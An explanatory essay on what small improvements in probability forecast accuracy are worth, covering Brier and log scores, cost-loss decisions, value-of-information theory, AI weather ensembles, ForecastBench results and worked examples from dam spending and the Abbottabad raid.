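# What small gains in forecast accuracy are worth when outcomes are mostly noise

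## What counts as a small accuracy gain near a predictability ceiling?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a borrower defaults within the year. Weather services, bookmakers, insurers, hospitals and investment funds all act on such numbers. In many fields the best forecasters are close to a limit set by chance, where further skill lowers their average error only slightly. The value of that slight improvement matters to anyone who pays for forecasts or competes on them, and estimating that value requires a way to measure the improvement.

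A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that 60% of the events given a 60% chance occur. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In *Prediction Without Markets*, a comparison of betting markets with polls and simple statistical models, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) give the example of New York, which has about 121 days of precipitation a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance of rain there every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

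### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring rules measure calibration and informativeness together by scoring each forecast against its outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the most familiar one, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

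Brier's paper includes an example of ten rain forecasts, which score 0.095 on this scale (his formula counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score). It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 30% each time, for a score of 0.21.

The log score is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and here higher is better. The same 60% forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the event happens and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces this rule back at least to 1952. Of two large public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

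Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what she believes. Someone who believes 60% expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she says so. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects 0.40, and if she retreats to 50%, she expects 0.25. The rules differ most near 0% and 100%. Correcting a probability from 50% to 51% improves the expected Brier score by the same tiny amount as correcting one from 1% to 2%, but the second correction improves the expected log score about twenty times as much as the first.

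### Noise that no forecaster can remove

Suppose that the correct probability of an event is p and a forecaster says f. Her expected Brier score is then

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The second term measures her error and is zero when f equals p, but she can't change the first term. When p is 60%, the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so she scores 0.24 on average even if her probability is exactly right. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls the avoidable part epistemic loss and the rest irreducible, or aleatoric, loss.

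The predictability ceiling is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach with the information obtainable at the time. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) contrast the return of a comet with the roll of a die. More data and better models can improve predictions of when the comet will return more or less indefinitely, but even a perfect forecast of a die roll is only a probability, so no further modelling can remove the error on individual rolls.

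Unlike dice rolls, most events have a predictability ceiling that depends on what information is obtainable at the time. A forecast of a film's total takings has one ceiling before release and a much higher one after the opening weekend. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) makes the general point that the "irreducible" part of an error is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster can observe. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a forecaster has reached the ceiling. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 60% on a large set of questions. Given information she did not have, half of those events might have had a 90% chance and the other half a 30% chance. Sixty per cent of them would still happen, so her calibration record would look flawless, but someone who could tell the two kinds apart would get a Brier score of 0.15, compared with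 her 0.24.

### A forecaster who disagrees by ten points

Suppose the consensus forecast, such as a market price, is 50% on every question in a long list of yes/no questions, and half of the events happen. A better-informed forecaster says 60% on half of the questions and 40% on the rest, and she is calibrated. Assume also that nobody could do better with the available information, so her forecasts are at the predictability ceiling.

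The consensus scores 0.25. She scores 0.24 on the 60% questions, as above, and the same on the 40% questions by symmetry. Her accuracy gain (the fall in average forecast error against a stated baseline) is 0.01.

The 0.01 gain corresponds to a ten-percentage-point difference between her forecast and the consensus, not a one-point difference. Both expected scores include the same noise term, but the consensus's also includes (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The gain equals the average squared distance between her forecast and the consensus, an identity that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove in general form. In their example, events have a 90% or a 10% chance, and a forecaster who always says 50% has an expected score 0.16 worse than one who gives the true chances, because each forecast is off by forty points (0.4² = 0.16).

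Ten points is also her edge, the difference between a forecaster's correct probability and the probability implied by the price or odds on offer. The gain is proportional to the square of the edge, so it shrinks quickly as the edge gets smaller. A forecaster who correctly differs from the implied probability by five points gains 0.0025. With a one-point edge the gain is 0.0001, which would be too small to show up in almost any table of results.

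The average also doesn't show how the disagreement is spread across questions. A forecaster can gain 0.01 as well by agreeing with the consensus on three questions out of four and correctly differing by twenty points on the fourth, or by agreeing on 24 questions out of 25 and knowing the answer to the last for certain. All of these forecasters are equal by Brier score, but someone who had to act on their forecasts might strongly prefer one over another.

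The identity holds only if the disagreement is correct. If the true probabilities were 50% all along, a forecaster who said 60% and 40% would score 0.26 and lose exactly as much as the informed forecaster gains. If they were 55% and 45%, she would score 0.25 and gain nothing, because she leaned the right way but twice as far as she should have. Where the consensus varies from question to question, she must be calibrated and must also have taken in whatever information the consensus already contains.

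Even when a forecaster is right to differ from the consensus by ten percentage points, her advantage is hard to detect in a short record. When the consensus is 50% and she correctly says 60%, her Brier score is better by 0.09 if the event happens and worse by 0.11 if it doesn't. Her average advantage is 0.01, but the typical swing on a single question is about ten times that. She would need about 400 independent questions before her lead was two standard errors above zero.

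Averaging forecasts only over events that happen can also make such a gain look small. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a blog essay on whether AI could far outpredict the best people, estimates how confident a near-optimal AI would be, on average, in an event that will happen and that a market puts at 50%. The estimates, from self-described napkin arithmetic, run from 54% to 62%. Even the four-point shift implies a larger typical disagreement with the market than the ten points in the 60/40 example. There, the informed forecaster's average on events that happen is only 52%, since she put 60% of them at 60% and the other 40% at 40%. For any calibrated forecaster facing a 50% market, the Brier gain is half of this shift. The essay's 54% therefore corresponds to a gain of 0.02 and a typical disagreement of about fourteen points, and its 62% to a gain of 0.06 and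 about twenty-four points, both of which would be large departures from a market price.

### The same gain against different baselines

Forecasters report accuracy gains in several units, and how large a gain of 0.01 looks depends heavily on the unit. One is the root mean squared error, the square root of the Brier score. Another is the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100% × (1 − √Brier score). Constant 50% forecasts score 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100.

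| Measure | Consensus | Better-informed forecaster | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.010, or 4% of total error |
| Root mean squared error | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010, or 2% |
| Brier Index | 50.0 | 51.0 | 1 point |
| Log score | −0.693 | −0.673 | 0.020 |
| Distance covered from consensus to ceiling | 0% | 100% | all of it |

The first and last rows use the same formula with different ideal forecasts. Atmospheric scientists call it a skill score, and Gneiting and Raftery define it as the forecaster's gain over a reference forecast divided by the gain an ideal forecaster would make. The ideal is customarily perfect foresight, which gives the informed forecaster a score of 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%. If the ideal is the predictability ceiling, she scores 0.01 / 0.01, or 100%. Her forecasts are the same in both cases, and her total advantage over the consensus is still 0.01.

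Baseball comes close to the invented example. Goel and colleagues scored forecasts for 19,633 major-league games. A baseline that gave the home team a 54% chance every time had a root mean squared error of 0.50, and the Las Vegas betting market had 0.49. Squaring these rounded figures gives mean squared errors of about 0.25 and 0.24. The winning frequencies at the market's different prices were spread around the overall average by about nine percentage points, roughly as the identity implies. A professional betting market with years of data therefore reduced the mean squared error by a little under 0.01 compared with knowing only which team was at home.

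Goel and colleagues measured errors in predicting the final margin of victory in American football. The error was 14.5 points for a model that used only home advantage, about 13.7 for a three-parameter model that added the two teams' recent records, and 13.3 for the betting markets. They stress that the markets beat the three-parameter model by only 3%. An Astral Codex Ten essay replies that this improvement is half as large as the one from learning how good the two teams are (the essay calls the units percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard). Both descriptions are accurate, but the 3% is a share of an error that consists mostly of luck, so almost any improvement would look small by that measure. The essay's comparison leaves out the luck, which makes it a better guide to how much forecasters have learned, but it doesn't show whether what they learned is useful.

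The same problem comes up in scoring AI forecasters. In March 2026 the best language models on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, had a Brier score of 0.103. Superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments, had 0.086. Kučinskas and colleagues, who help run the benchmark, judge the size of this 0.017 gap by comparing it with the models' own progress, and find that it equals a little more than one year's improvement. A forum post, *The copier line*, uses a stricter baseline, the market price shown alongside the question. By its reckoning, copying the price scores 70.93 on the Brier Index, and superforecasters score 4.67 points more. Copying the price would therefore achieve about four fifths of their lead over someone who answers 50% to everything. Only the remaining fifth could be useful to someone who already has the price, and the evidence for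 it is thin, since it is statistically significant only without a correction for the hundreds of other entries tested.

Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared because, as Gneiting and Raftery warn, the comparison mixes up the forecaster's skill with the predictability of the events. Bookmakers' Brier score of 0.24 on baseball therefore does not show that they are worse than a forecaster who scored 0.086 on ForecastBench.

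### From a score to a value

Goel and colleagues doubt that differences of a few per cent matter much in politics, policy or business, where decisions are infrequent and a forecast is only one of many sources of error. They accept that small differences may add up to large advantages in betting and high-frequency trading. Their claim is about how forecasts are used, so a scoring rule can't settle it.

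If a contract costs 50 cents and pays a dollar when an event happens, it is worth 60 cents to the 60/40 forecaster when she puts the chance at 60%. Her expected profit on a single bet is 20% of the stake before fees, from a forecast with 4% less error than the consensus. The same forecast is worth nothing to a manager who will cancel a project only if the chance of failure exceeds 70%, because she would continue the project whether the forecast was 40%, 50% or 60%.

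The value of a 0.01 gain depends on who holds the forecast, what they can do differently because of it, and how ten points of correct disagreement turn into money, safety or advantage.

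## When does a slightly better probability improve a decision?

A forecast can only help someone who might act differently because of it. The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding with it minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. De Lara and Gossner (2019) set out the calculation in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*. For each probability p that a user might hold, v(p) is the expected payoff of the best action. The value of a forecast is the average of v over the probabilities the user might hold after seeing it, minus v at the user's starting probability.

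A calibrated forecast can't have negative value, before subtracting its price, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. Its value is zero exactly when some action that was best without the forecast remains best whatever the forecast turns out to be. For example, a manager who would cancel a project only above a 70% chance of failure gains nothing if no possible forecast would move his estimate across that threshold.

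### Paying to avoid a loss

Meteorologists usually work with the cost-loss problem, also called the umbrella problem (Katz and Murphy, 1987, *Quality/Value Relationship for Imperfect Information in the Umbrella Problem*). A user can pay C for protection or risk losing L if a harmful event happens. Protection costs C whatever happens, while going without costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the event, so he should pay when p exceeds C/L. This ratio is his decision threshold, the probability at which the two actions are equally good. An orchard owner who can spend $200 on heaters to save $1,000 of fruit should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient faces much the same problem.

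Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, derive the same rule and point out that p has to be how often the event follows such a forecast. This equals the stated probability if the forecast is calibrated. If it isn't, users have to correct the probability before comparing it with C/L.

In the earlier example of the 60/40 forecaster and the 50% consensus, suppose L is $1,000 and protection costs $500, so the user's threshold for buying protection is 50%. With only the consensus, he spends $500 on average whether he buys protection or not. With the better forecast, he pays $500 for protection when the forecast is 60%, and goes unprotected when it is 40%, which costs him $400 on average. His average cost across both kinds of question is $450, so the better forecast is worth $50 per decision, or 5% of L.

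If protection costs $550, his threshold is 55%, and without the forecast he would go unprotected, at an average cost of $500. He still goes unprotected when the forecast is 40%, but when it is 60% he buys protection, paying $550 instead of losing an expected $600. That saves him an average of $50 half of the time, so the forecast is worth $25, or 2.5% of L. The forecast is worth nothing to him if his threshold is 60% or more, because neither forecast gives him a reason to buy protection, or if it is 40% or less, because neither gives him a reason to go without it.

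Even a tiny edge can matter to a user who is exactly at the threshold. A one-point edge brings only a hundredth of the accuracy gain in the 40/60 example, but it would still save a user with a 50% threshold 0.5% of L, a tenth of what the ten-point edge saves. It would save nothing for a user whose threshold is below 49% or above 51%.

### Confident, undecided and flexible users

De Lara and Gossner work out in general how much a small amount of information is worth. Suppose the information moves a user's probability up or down by a small amount e, with equal chances. A user they call confident has a single best action that stays best after any small change of belief, so the information is worth nothing. An undecided user starts with two actions tied, and the information's value is proportional to e. A flexible user can adjust an action by degrees, like an investor deciding how much to buy,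 and the value is proportional to e².

In one of their examples, a user can bet against an event (which pays 3 if it does not happen and nothing if it does), bet on it (2.5 if it happens and nothing if it does not) or take a safe 2. Betting against the event is best when its probability is below 1/3, and betting on it is best above 4/5. (A later passage in the paper gives these switching points as 1/2 and 3/4, which doesn't fit the payoffs.) Someone who starts at 1/2 is confident in his choice, since he would still take the safe 2 if his probability moved ten points either way. Someone who starts at 4/5 is undecided between the safe 2 and betting on the event. If his probability rises by e, he bets on the event and expects 2.5 × (0.8 + e) = 2 + 2.5e. If it falls by e, he takes the safe 2. His average gain is 1.25e, so a ten-point move is worth 0.125 and a one-point move is worth 0.0125.

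The same paper has an insurance example in which one person can be in any of these positions. The owner of a valuable good can insure it against total loss for any amount, and the insurer charges a fixed fee plus a premium proportional to the cover. Because of the fee, a very small amount of cover is never worth buying. If she thinks a loss is unlikely, she buys none, and slightly bad news doesn't change that. At some threshold probability she is indifferent between no insurance and a substantial amount, so the same news determines whether she insures at all. Above the threshold she already has cover, and she responds to the news by adjusting it by an amount roughly proportional to e. But her old cover was already close to the best level, and a small departure from that level does her very little harm. The harm grows with the square of the departure, so halving e cuts the value of the news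 to a quarter.

*Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, 2026) gives an exact formula for the value of a forecast in a simple flexible problem. A customer picks a number, such as how much to produce, and loses a stake multiplied by the squared distance between that number and the right one. A forecast is worth the stake times the reduction in expected squared error. If the right number is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, that reduction is the fall in the Brier score, so lowering the score by 0.01 is worth 1% of the stake.

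### Can the first bit of information be worthless?

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero for a decision-maker who starts with none. This means that the value of a small amount, divided by that amount, shrinks towards zero as the amount does. Larger amounts are worth something, so the value must grow at an increasing rate over some range. *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2021) points out that such increasing returns can push a firm to extremes in how much it experiments.

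The result also applies to someone who already has a good forecast, because the starting point can be whatever he currently believes. When its conditions hold, it suggests that the last small improvement near a predictability ceiling is worth almost nothing. Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible signals and required the information and the user's best action to vary smoothly with the amount of information. Later papers loosened these requirements. De Lara and Gilotte, for instance, showed in 2007 that the marginal value is zero whenever the average movement in belief shrinks faster than the amount of information does.

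De Lara and Gossner found many cases in which the marginal value is not zero. It depends on the user and on how one measures the amount of information:

| Information, and the measure of its amount | Confident | Undecided | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief moves up or down by e, amount measured as e | zero | positive | zero |
| Belief moves up or down by e, amount measured as e² | zero | infinite | positive |
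| Steady but noisy evidence, measured by time spent observing | zero | infinite | positive |
| Rare but telling events, measured by time spent observing | zero or positive | positive | positive |

"Infinite" here means that the value rises so steeply at first that the user would buy at least a little at any fixed price per unit. Steady evidence has this effect on an undecided user because in a short time t it typically moves his belief by an amount proportional to the square root of t. Rare events can be valuable even to a confident user if a single one would change his decision. For example, a smoke alarm is worth having even though it almost never goes off and the householder is rightly confident that the house is not on fire.

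An accuracy gain measured by the Brier score corresponds to e², so the second row of the table applies. Measured this way, even a very small gain has some value for flexible and undecided users, and only confident users can ignore it.

### From the Brier score to the average saving

A forecaster who publishes for many people doesn't know their thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her Brier score is exactly twice the average loss her errors cause them.

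Suppose L is 1, so that protection costs the same as the user's threshold t. He protects himself if the forecast f is at least t. If the event happens, with perfect foresight he would have paid t for protection. If t is above f, he went without and lost 1, which is 1 − t more than necessary. The average of this excess over all thresholds is (1 − f)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, he needed no protection, so he wasted t if t is at or below f, and the average over all thresholds is f²/2. In both cases the average avoidable cost is half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is half the Brier score.

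An accuracy gain of 0.01 therefore saves 0.5% of L on average. The worked example gives the same average. Its saving was 5% of L at a threshold of 50% and fell in a straight line to zero at 40% and 60%, so it averaged 2.5% over that fifth of the thresholds and 0.5% over all of them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues credit an equivalent result to the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1969). In his version, when users' thresholds are evenly spread, their total saving as a share of what perfect foresight would save them equals the Brier skill score, which was 4% in the 40/60 example.

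Real users' thresholds may not be evenly spread, and the average saving can be far from what any one user saves. The average is a tenth of the saving for a user with a 50% threshold, and it is too high for every user whose threshold is outside the range from 40% to 60%.

The same averaging applies to a single user who faces many decisions. Suppose his threshold is fixed, the consensus probability varies, and a better forecaster correctly moves it by ten points each time. If the consensus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, most of her corrections don't change his decision, and his saving is again about 0.5% of L per decision. If the consensus always falls within 20 points of his threshold, the saving rises to 1.25%. A smaller edge changes fewer decisions and improves each by less, so the total saving from many yes/no choices is proportional to the square of the edge, as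 it is for one flexible choice.

### Equal accuracy, unequal value

A forecaster can gain 0.01 over a 50% consensus through many small corrections or a few large ones. The table gives the saving from each of three such forecasters, as a percentage of L, at several thresholds. Thresholds equally far below 50% give the same savings.

| Threshold | Ten points on every question | Twenty points on a quarter | Certainty on one in 25 |
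|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 65% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Users whose decision threshold is near 50% should prefer many small corrections to a forecast. When the threshold is high or low, rare large corrections are preferable because small ones never move the forecast across the threshold.

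In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every user, whatever their options and preferences. De Lara and Gossner summarise his condition: someone could reproduce the worse source by garbling the better one, which means scrambling its messages at random without looking at the outcome. For example, if we swap the 60/40 forecaster's two forecasts on a randomly chosen quarter of the questions, events happen 55% of the time after a "high" message (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%) and 45% of the time after a "low" one. A calibrated 55/45 forecaster offers the same information, so nobody should prefer her to the 60/40 forecaster. In the table, by contrast, each forecaster beats each of the others at some threshold, so none is a garbled version of another and no ranking would suit everyone.

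A forecast can therefore be more accurate than another and yet worth less to some users, as Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer showed for the cost-loss problem in 1987. A forecaster who knows the answer to one question in 50 gains 0.005, half as much as the 60/40 forecaster. But at a threshold of 65% she saves the user 0.35% of L, while the 60/40 forecaster saves him nothing. This can happen because a single score can't capture both of the independent properties that determine a forecast's value to a user. *Predictability and economic value* identifies these as the share of events the forecast catches and the share of non-events that set off a false alarm.

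Poor calibration produces another kind of reversal. Suppose a forecaster says 60% and 40% when the true chances are 54% and 46%. Her Brier score is 0.252, slightly worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. A user with a 50% threshold should still prefer her forecasts, which save him 2% of L, because she puts each question on the correct side of his threshold. A user with a 58% threshold who acted on her 60% forecasts would buy protection that costs more than it saves. He would do better to use the consensus, or to correct her forecasts for overconfidence first.

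In a model by Lukyanov and Ogorodnikov, a less accurate first forecast can leave a customer better off over two decisions. The forecasting service has a persistent bias that customers don't know, and its forecasts depend more on this bias when the service has collected little evidence. A weak first forecast is less useful for the first decision, but customers learn more from it about the bias, which they can then correct for in the second. In the numerical example, collecting more evidence raises the value of the first forecast from 0.023 to 0.083 but lowers the value of the second by more, from 0.371 to 0.273.

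### Which users gain from AI weather forecasts?

Weather researchers measure a forecast's usefulness by its relative economic value, which is the saving from using the forecast instead of knowing only how often the event happens, divided by the saving from perfect foresight. A value of 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. In the 40/60 example, the forecast saves the user with a 50% threshold $50 per decision and perfect foresight would save him $250, so the forecast's relative economic value is 0.2.

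Researchers usually plot this number against C/L. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, notes that the curve peaks where C/L equals the frequency of the event. A user with that ratio has no reason to prefer either action before seeing a forecast. For all other users, the past frequency already favours one action, so a forecast has to change that choice to be useful.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, modified Aardvark Weather, an AI system that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They made parts of it random, produced an ensemble of 49 forecasts for each occasion, and used the share that predicted an event as its probability. The events were unusually high or low values of temperature, wind and pressure, such as temperatures in the top tenth for the place. One day ahead, the single forecast helped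 only users with a C/L between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble helped users with a C/L between 0.01 and 0.89.

The ensemble helped people whose protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to their possible loss, while the single forecast had not helped them at all. A single forecast amounts to a probability of 0% or 100%. Someone with cheap protection and a large possible loss needs to know about a 5% risk, which a single forecast usually leaves out. Someone with expensive protection needs to know when a predicted event is far from certain.

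Older comparisons of conventional forecasts found the same pattern. In *Decisions decisions*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, the single forecast has no value at high or low cost-loss ratios, and the ensemble has more value at every ratio. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reports that most users did better with the ensemble one day ahead, except those with a ratio between about 0.2 and 0.5. In an ECMWF newsletter article, forecasts of four kinds of event were all skilful by the usual scores, but none was useful above a ratio of about 0.6.

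Almeida and colleagues also found large differences in value without matching differences in accuracy. For temperature at weather stations one day ahead, the average of the 49 forecasts had the same typical error as the single forecast, but peak relative economic value was about 0.7 for the ensemble and 0.47 for the single forecast. At Pacific stations two to four days ahead, the ensemble average was up to 13% less accurate than the single forecast, yet the ensemble was still more valuable. The comparison covers one test year and only about 30 Pacific stations. The accuracy figures describe the average forecast, while the users acted on probabilities.

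These gains come from adding probabilities to a forecast that had none, which is a bigger change than slightly improving existing probabilities. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, compared two systems that both give probabilities, Google DeepMind's AI model GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble. GenCast's largest improvements on a standard accuracy score were often between 10% and 30%. For extreme heat one day ahead, its relative economic value at a C/L of 0.05 was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's ensemble. For tropical cyclones at a C/L of 0.01, it was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five days. These results show that users with low thresholds can gain a lot from better probabilities of rare events, but because they are ratios, they don't measure how much money or how many lives the better forecast would save.

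*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI models often fail to provide value at still lower thresholds, below a C/L of 0.01, for rain, wind speed and a measure of pressure high in the atmosphere. The limited size of ensembles may be part of the reason. The lowest probability above zero that an ensemble of 50 forecasts can give is 2%, so a user who wants to act at 0.5% can't tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

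Published value curves can also make a forecast look more useful than it is. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on extreme rain over the next six hours, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both report the highest value that any action threshold would have achieved for each kind of user. The road-icing paper warns that a user who had to choose a threshold in advance might not reach this potential value. Almeida and colleagues instead assumed that users act whenever the stated probability reaches C/L, so their figures depend on how well calibrated the forecasts were.

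For an electricity company deciding when to send out repair crews, the stakes can matter more than the forecast. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) uses AI weather models to predict power cuts. It finds that the forecasts' relative economic value peaks at a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.022, close to the frequency of the event. That peak falls by 20%, from 0.377 one day ahead to 0.302 five days ahead. The paper also estimates that a company could spend up to $1,546 per county per day on staging crews early and still break even under the central assumptions. That limit is ten times as high if lost electricity is worth $5,000 per megawatt-hour and early staging speeds up repairs by 50%.

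## What is a better probability worth in a single irreversible choice?

An electricity company faces a new storm every few weeks, but some choices come up only once and can't be reversed. Suppose a government can spend $30 million on strengthening a dam to avert a loss of $100 million, and puts the chance of that loss at 30%. Its expected cost is then $30 million whether it acts or not, so 30% is also its decision threshold. New evidence is equally likely to move its estimate to 33% or 27%. At 33% it acts and pays $30 million. At 27% it doesn't act, and its expected loss is $27 million. The evidence therefore lowers its expected cost to $28.5 million, the average of the two, and is worth $1.5 million.

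If the estimate starts at 10%, the same three-point change moves it to 7% or 13%. The government leaves the dam alone either way, so the evidence is worth nothing. The accuracy gain is 0.0009 in both examples, less than a tenth of the gain in the 60/40 example.

Larger stakes multiply these values. If the work costs $30 billion and averts a loss of $100 billion, evidence that can move the estimate by only three points is worth $1.5 billion when the estimate starts at the 30% threshold, so a $500 million study that provides it is a bargain. But if the estimate starts at 10%, the same evidence is worth nothing, however large the project, because it can't change the decision.

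That changes if the possible loss grows and the cost of acting doesn't. With a cost of $30 million and a loss of $300 million, the threshold is 10%, and a three-percentage-point movement around 10% is worth $4.5 million. Evidence can also be valuable when the estimate is far from the threshold, if it has a small chance of changing the estimate a lot. In the original example, suppose a test has a 5% chance of raising the estimate from 10% to 50%, and otherwise lowers it to about 8%. The test is worth $1 million, because one time in twenty the government will spend $30 million to avert an expected loss of $50 million.

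### How much accuracy do coarse categories lose?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tell this story and measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are expressed this vaguely.

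They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes/no questions about world politics, from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. The seven-category version corresponds to official phrases such as "unlikely" and "even chance", the three-category version to low, medium and high confidence, and the two-category version to phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the average rise in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

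| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Superforecasters, the top 2% each year, lose by far the most from rounding. Their percentage losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories, about 7%, multiplies her score by nearly thirteen but raises it by less than 0.005. The medians are less sensitive to such cases.

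Because accuracy gains equal squared distances, a calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over the scale would lose about 0.002 in absolute terms by reporting in seven categories, 0.009 in three and 0.021 in two. If she reported only low, medium or high confidence, her loss would be about as large as the accuracy gap between the 60/40 forecaster and the consensus.

Rounding made superforecasters less accurate across the whole scale, though least around 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, as one would expect if many of them were overconfident. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories of probability. Forecasters who had an hour's training in probability, or who worked in teams, could also use more categories than others of similar accuracy. Education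 and numeracy made no clear difference. The forecasts came on average 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not hold for events years away.

In the dam example, rounding to seven categories does no harm, because the government's 27% and 33% become about 21% and 36%, still on the correct sides of its threshold. With three categories, both become 17%, so the government leaves the dam alone either way and loses the whole $1.5 million.

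### Which estimates mattered at Abbottabad?

In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, collect the estimates President Obama heard. The head of the CIA team said 95%, most people said about 80%, Michael Morell of the CIA said 60%, and the lowest estimates were 40% or even 30%. The average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is 69%. By their account, Obama settled on about 50%.

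Whether these differences mattered depends on the harm from raiding the wrong house compared with the gain from finding bin Laden. If the two were equal, and leaving aside the other options, a raid was justified at any probability above 50%. Moving from 95% to 60% should then not have changed an adviser's recommendation, but moving from 60% to 40% should have reversed it. If the harm was less than about 43% of the gain, the threshold was below 30% and even the lowest estimate justified a raid.

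Obama's threshold can't have been much above 50%. In The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011), recorded days after the raid, he described "a 55/45 situation" and said he had concluded the raid was worth the risk. So the disagreement between estimates of 60% and 95% probably made no difference to his choice.

Even the 40% estimate came from someone who wanted to act. Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, gave that figure in one meeting and added that it was 38% better than anything they had had before, according to a Washington Post account quoted in emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After Bin Laden* (2011). ABC News' *President Obama Tells Vanity Fair He Was Prepared to Have Bin Laden* (2012) reports that Leiter preferred a drone strike to a raid, and that Vice President Biden thought the intelligence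 was not yet good enough to act on. Obama said he chose the raid to get proof of who was there, collect any useful documents and limit harm to the neighbours, reasons that had little to do with the exact probability.

Biden's objection was about timing, and a single probability isn't enough to resolve it. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that analysts should also report how much their estimate might change with more time. They describe three hypothetical cases, each starting at 70%. Suppose a successful raid is worth 100, a raid on the wrong house is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. Raiding immediately is then worth 70 − 30 = 40.

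| What a month's delay would bring | Value of waiting, then deciding | Highest acceptable risk of losing the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 40 | 0% |
| 80% (three times in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 45 | 11% |
| Certainty that he is there (35%), certainty that he is not (15%), or no change (50%) | 55 | 27% |

The option to wait is valuable only if the new evidence might lead Obama to call off the raid. When the estimate can't fall below 60%, a month's delay achieves nothing, and any risk that bin Laden might escape is a reason to go at once. When conclusive evidence is likely, Obama should wait even though 70% is well above his threshold, unless the risk of losing the chance is more than 27%. (The last column assumes that this risk is the same whatever the evidence would have shown.)

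The real decision probably moved from the bottom of this table towards the top. The CIA brought Obama its evidence in August 2010, and he told the agency to keep building the case while the military prepared. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that by April 2011 analysts may have exhausted nearly every way of learning more, while the danger that bin Laden would notice the surveillance kept growing.

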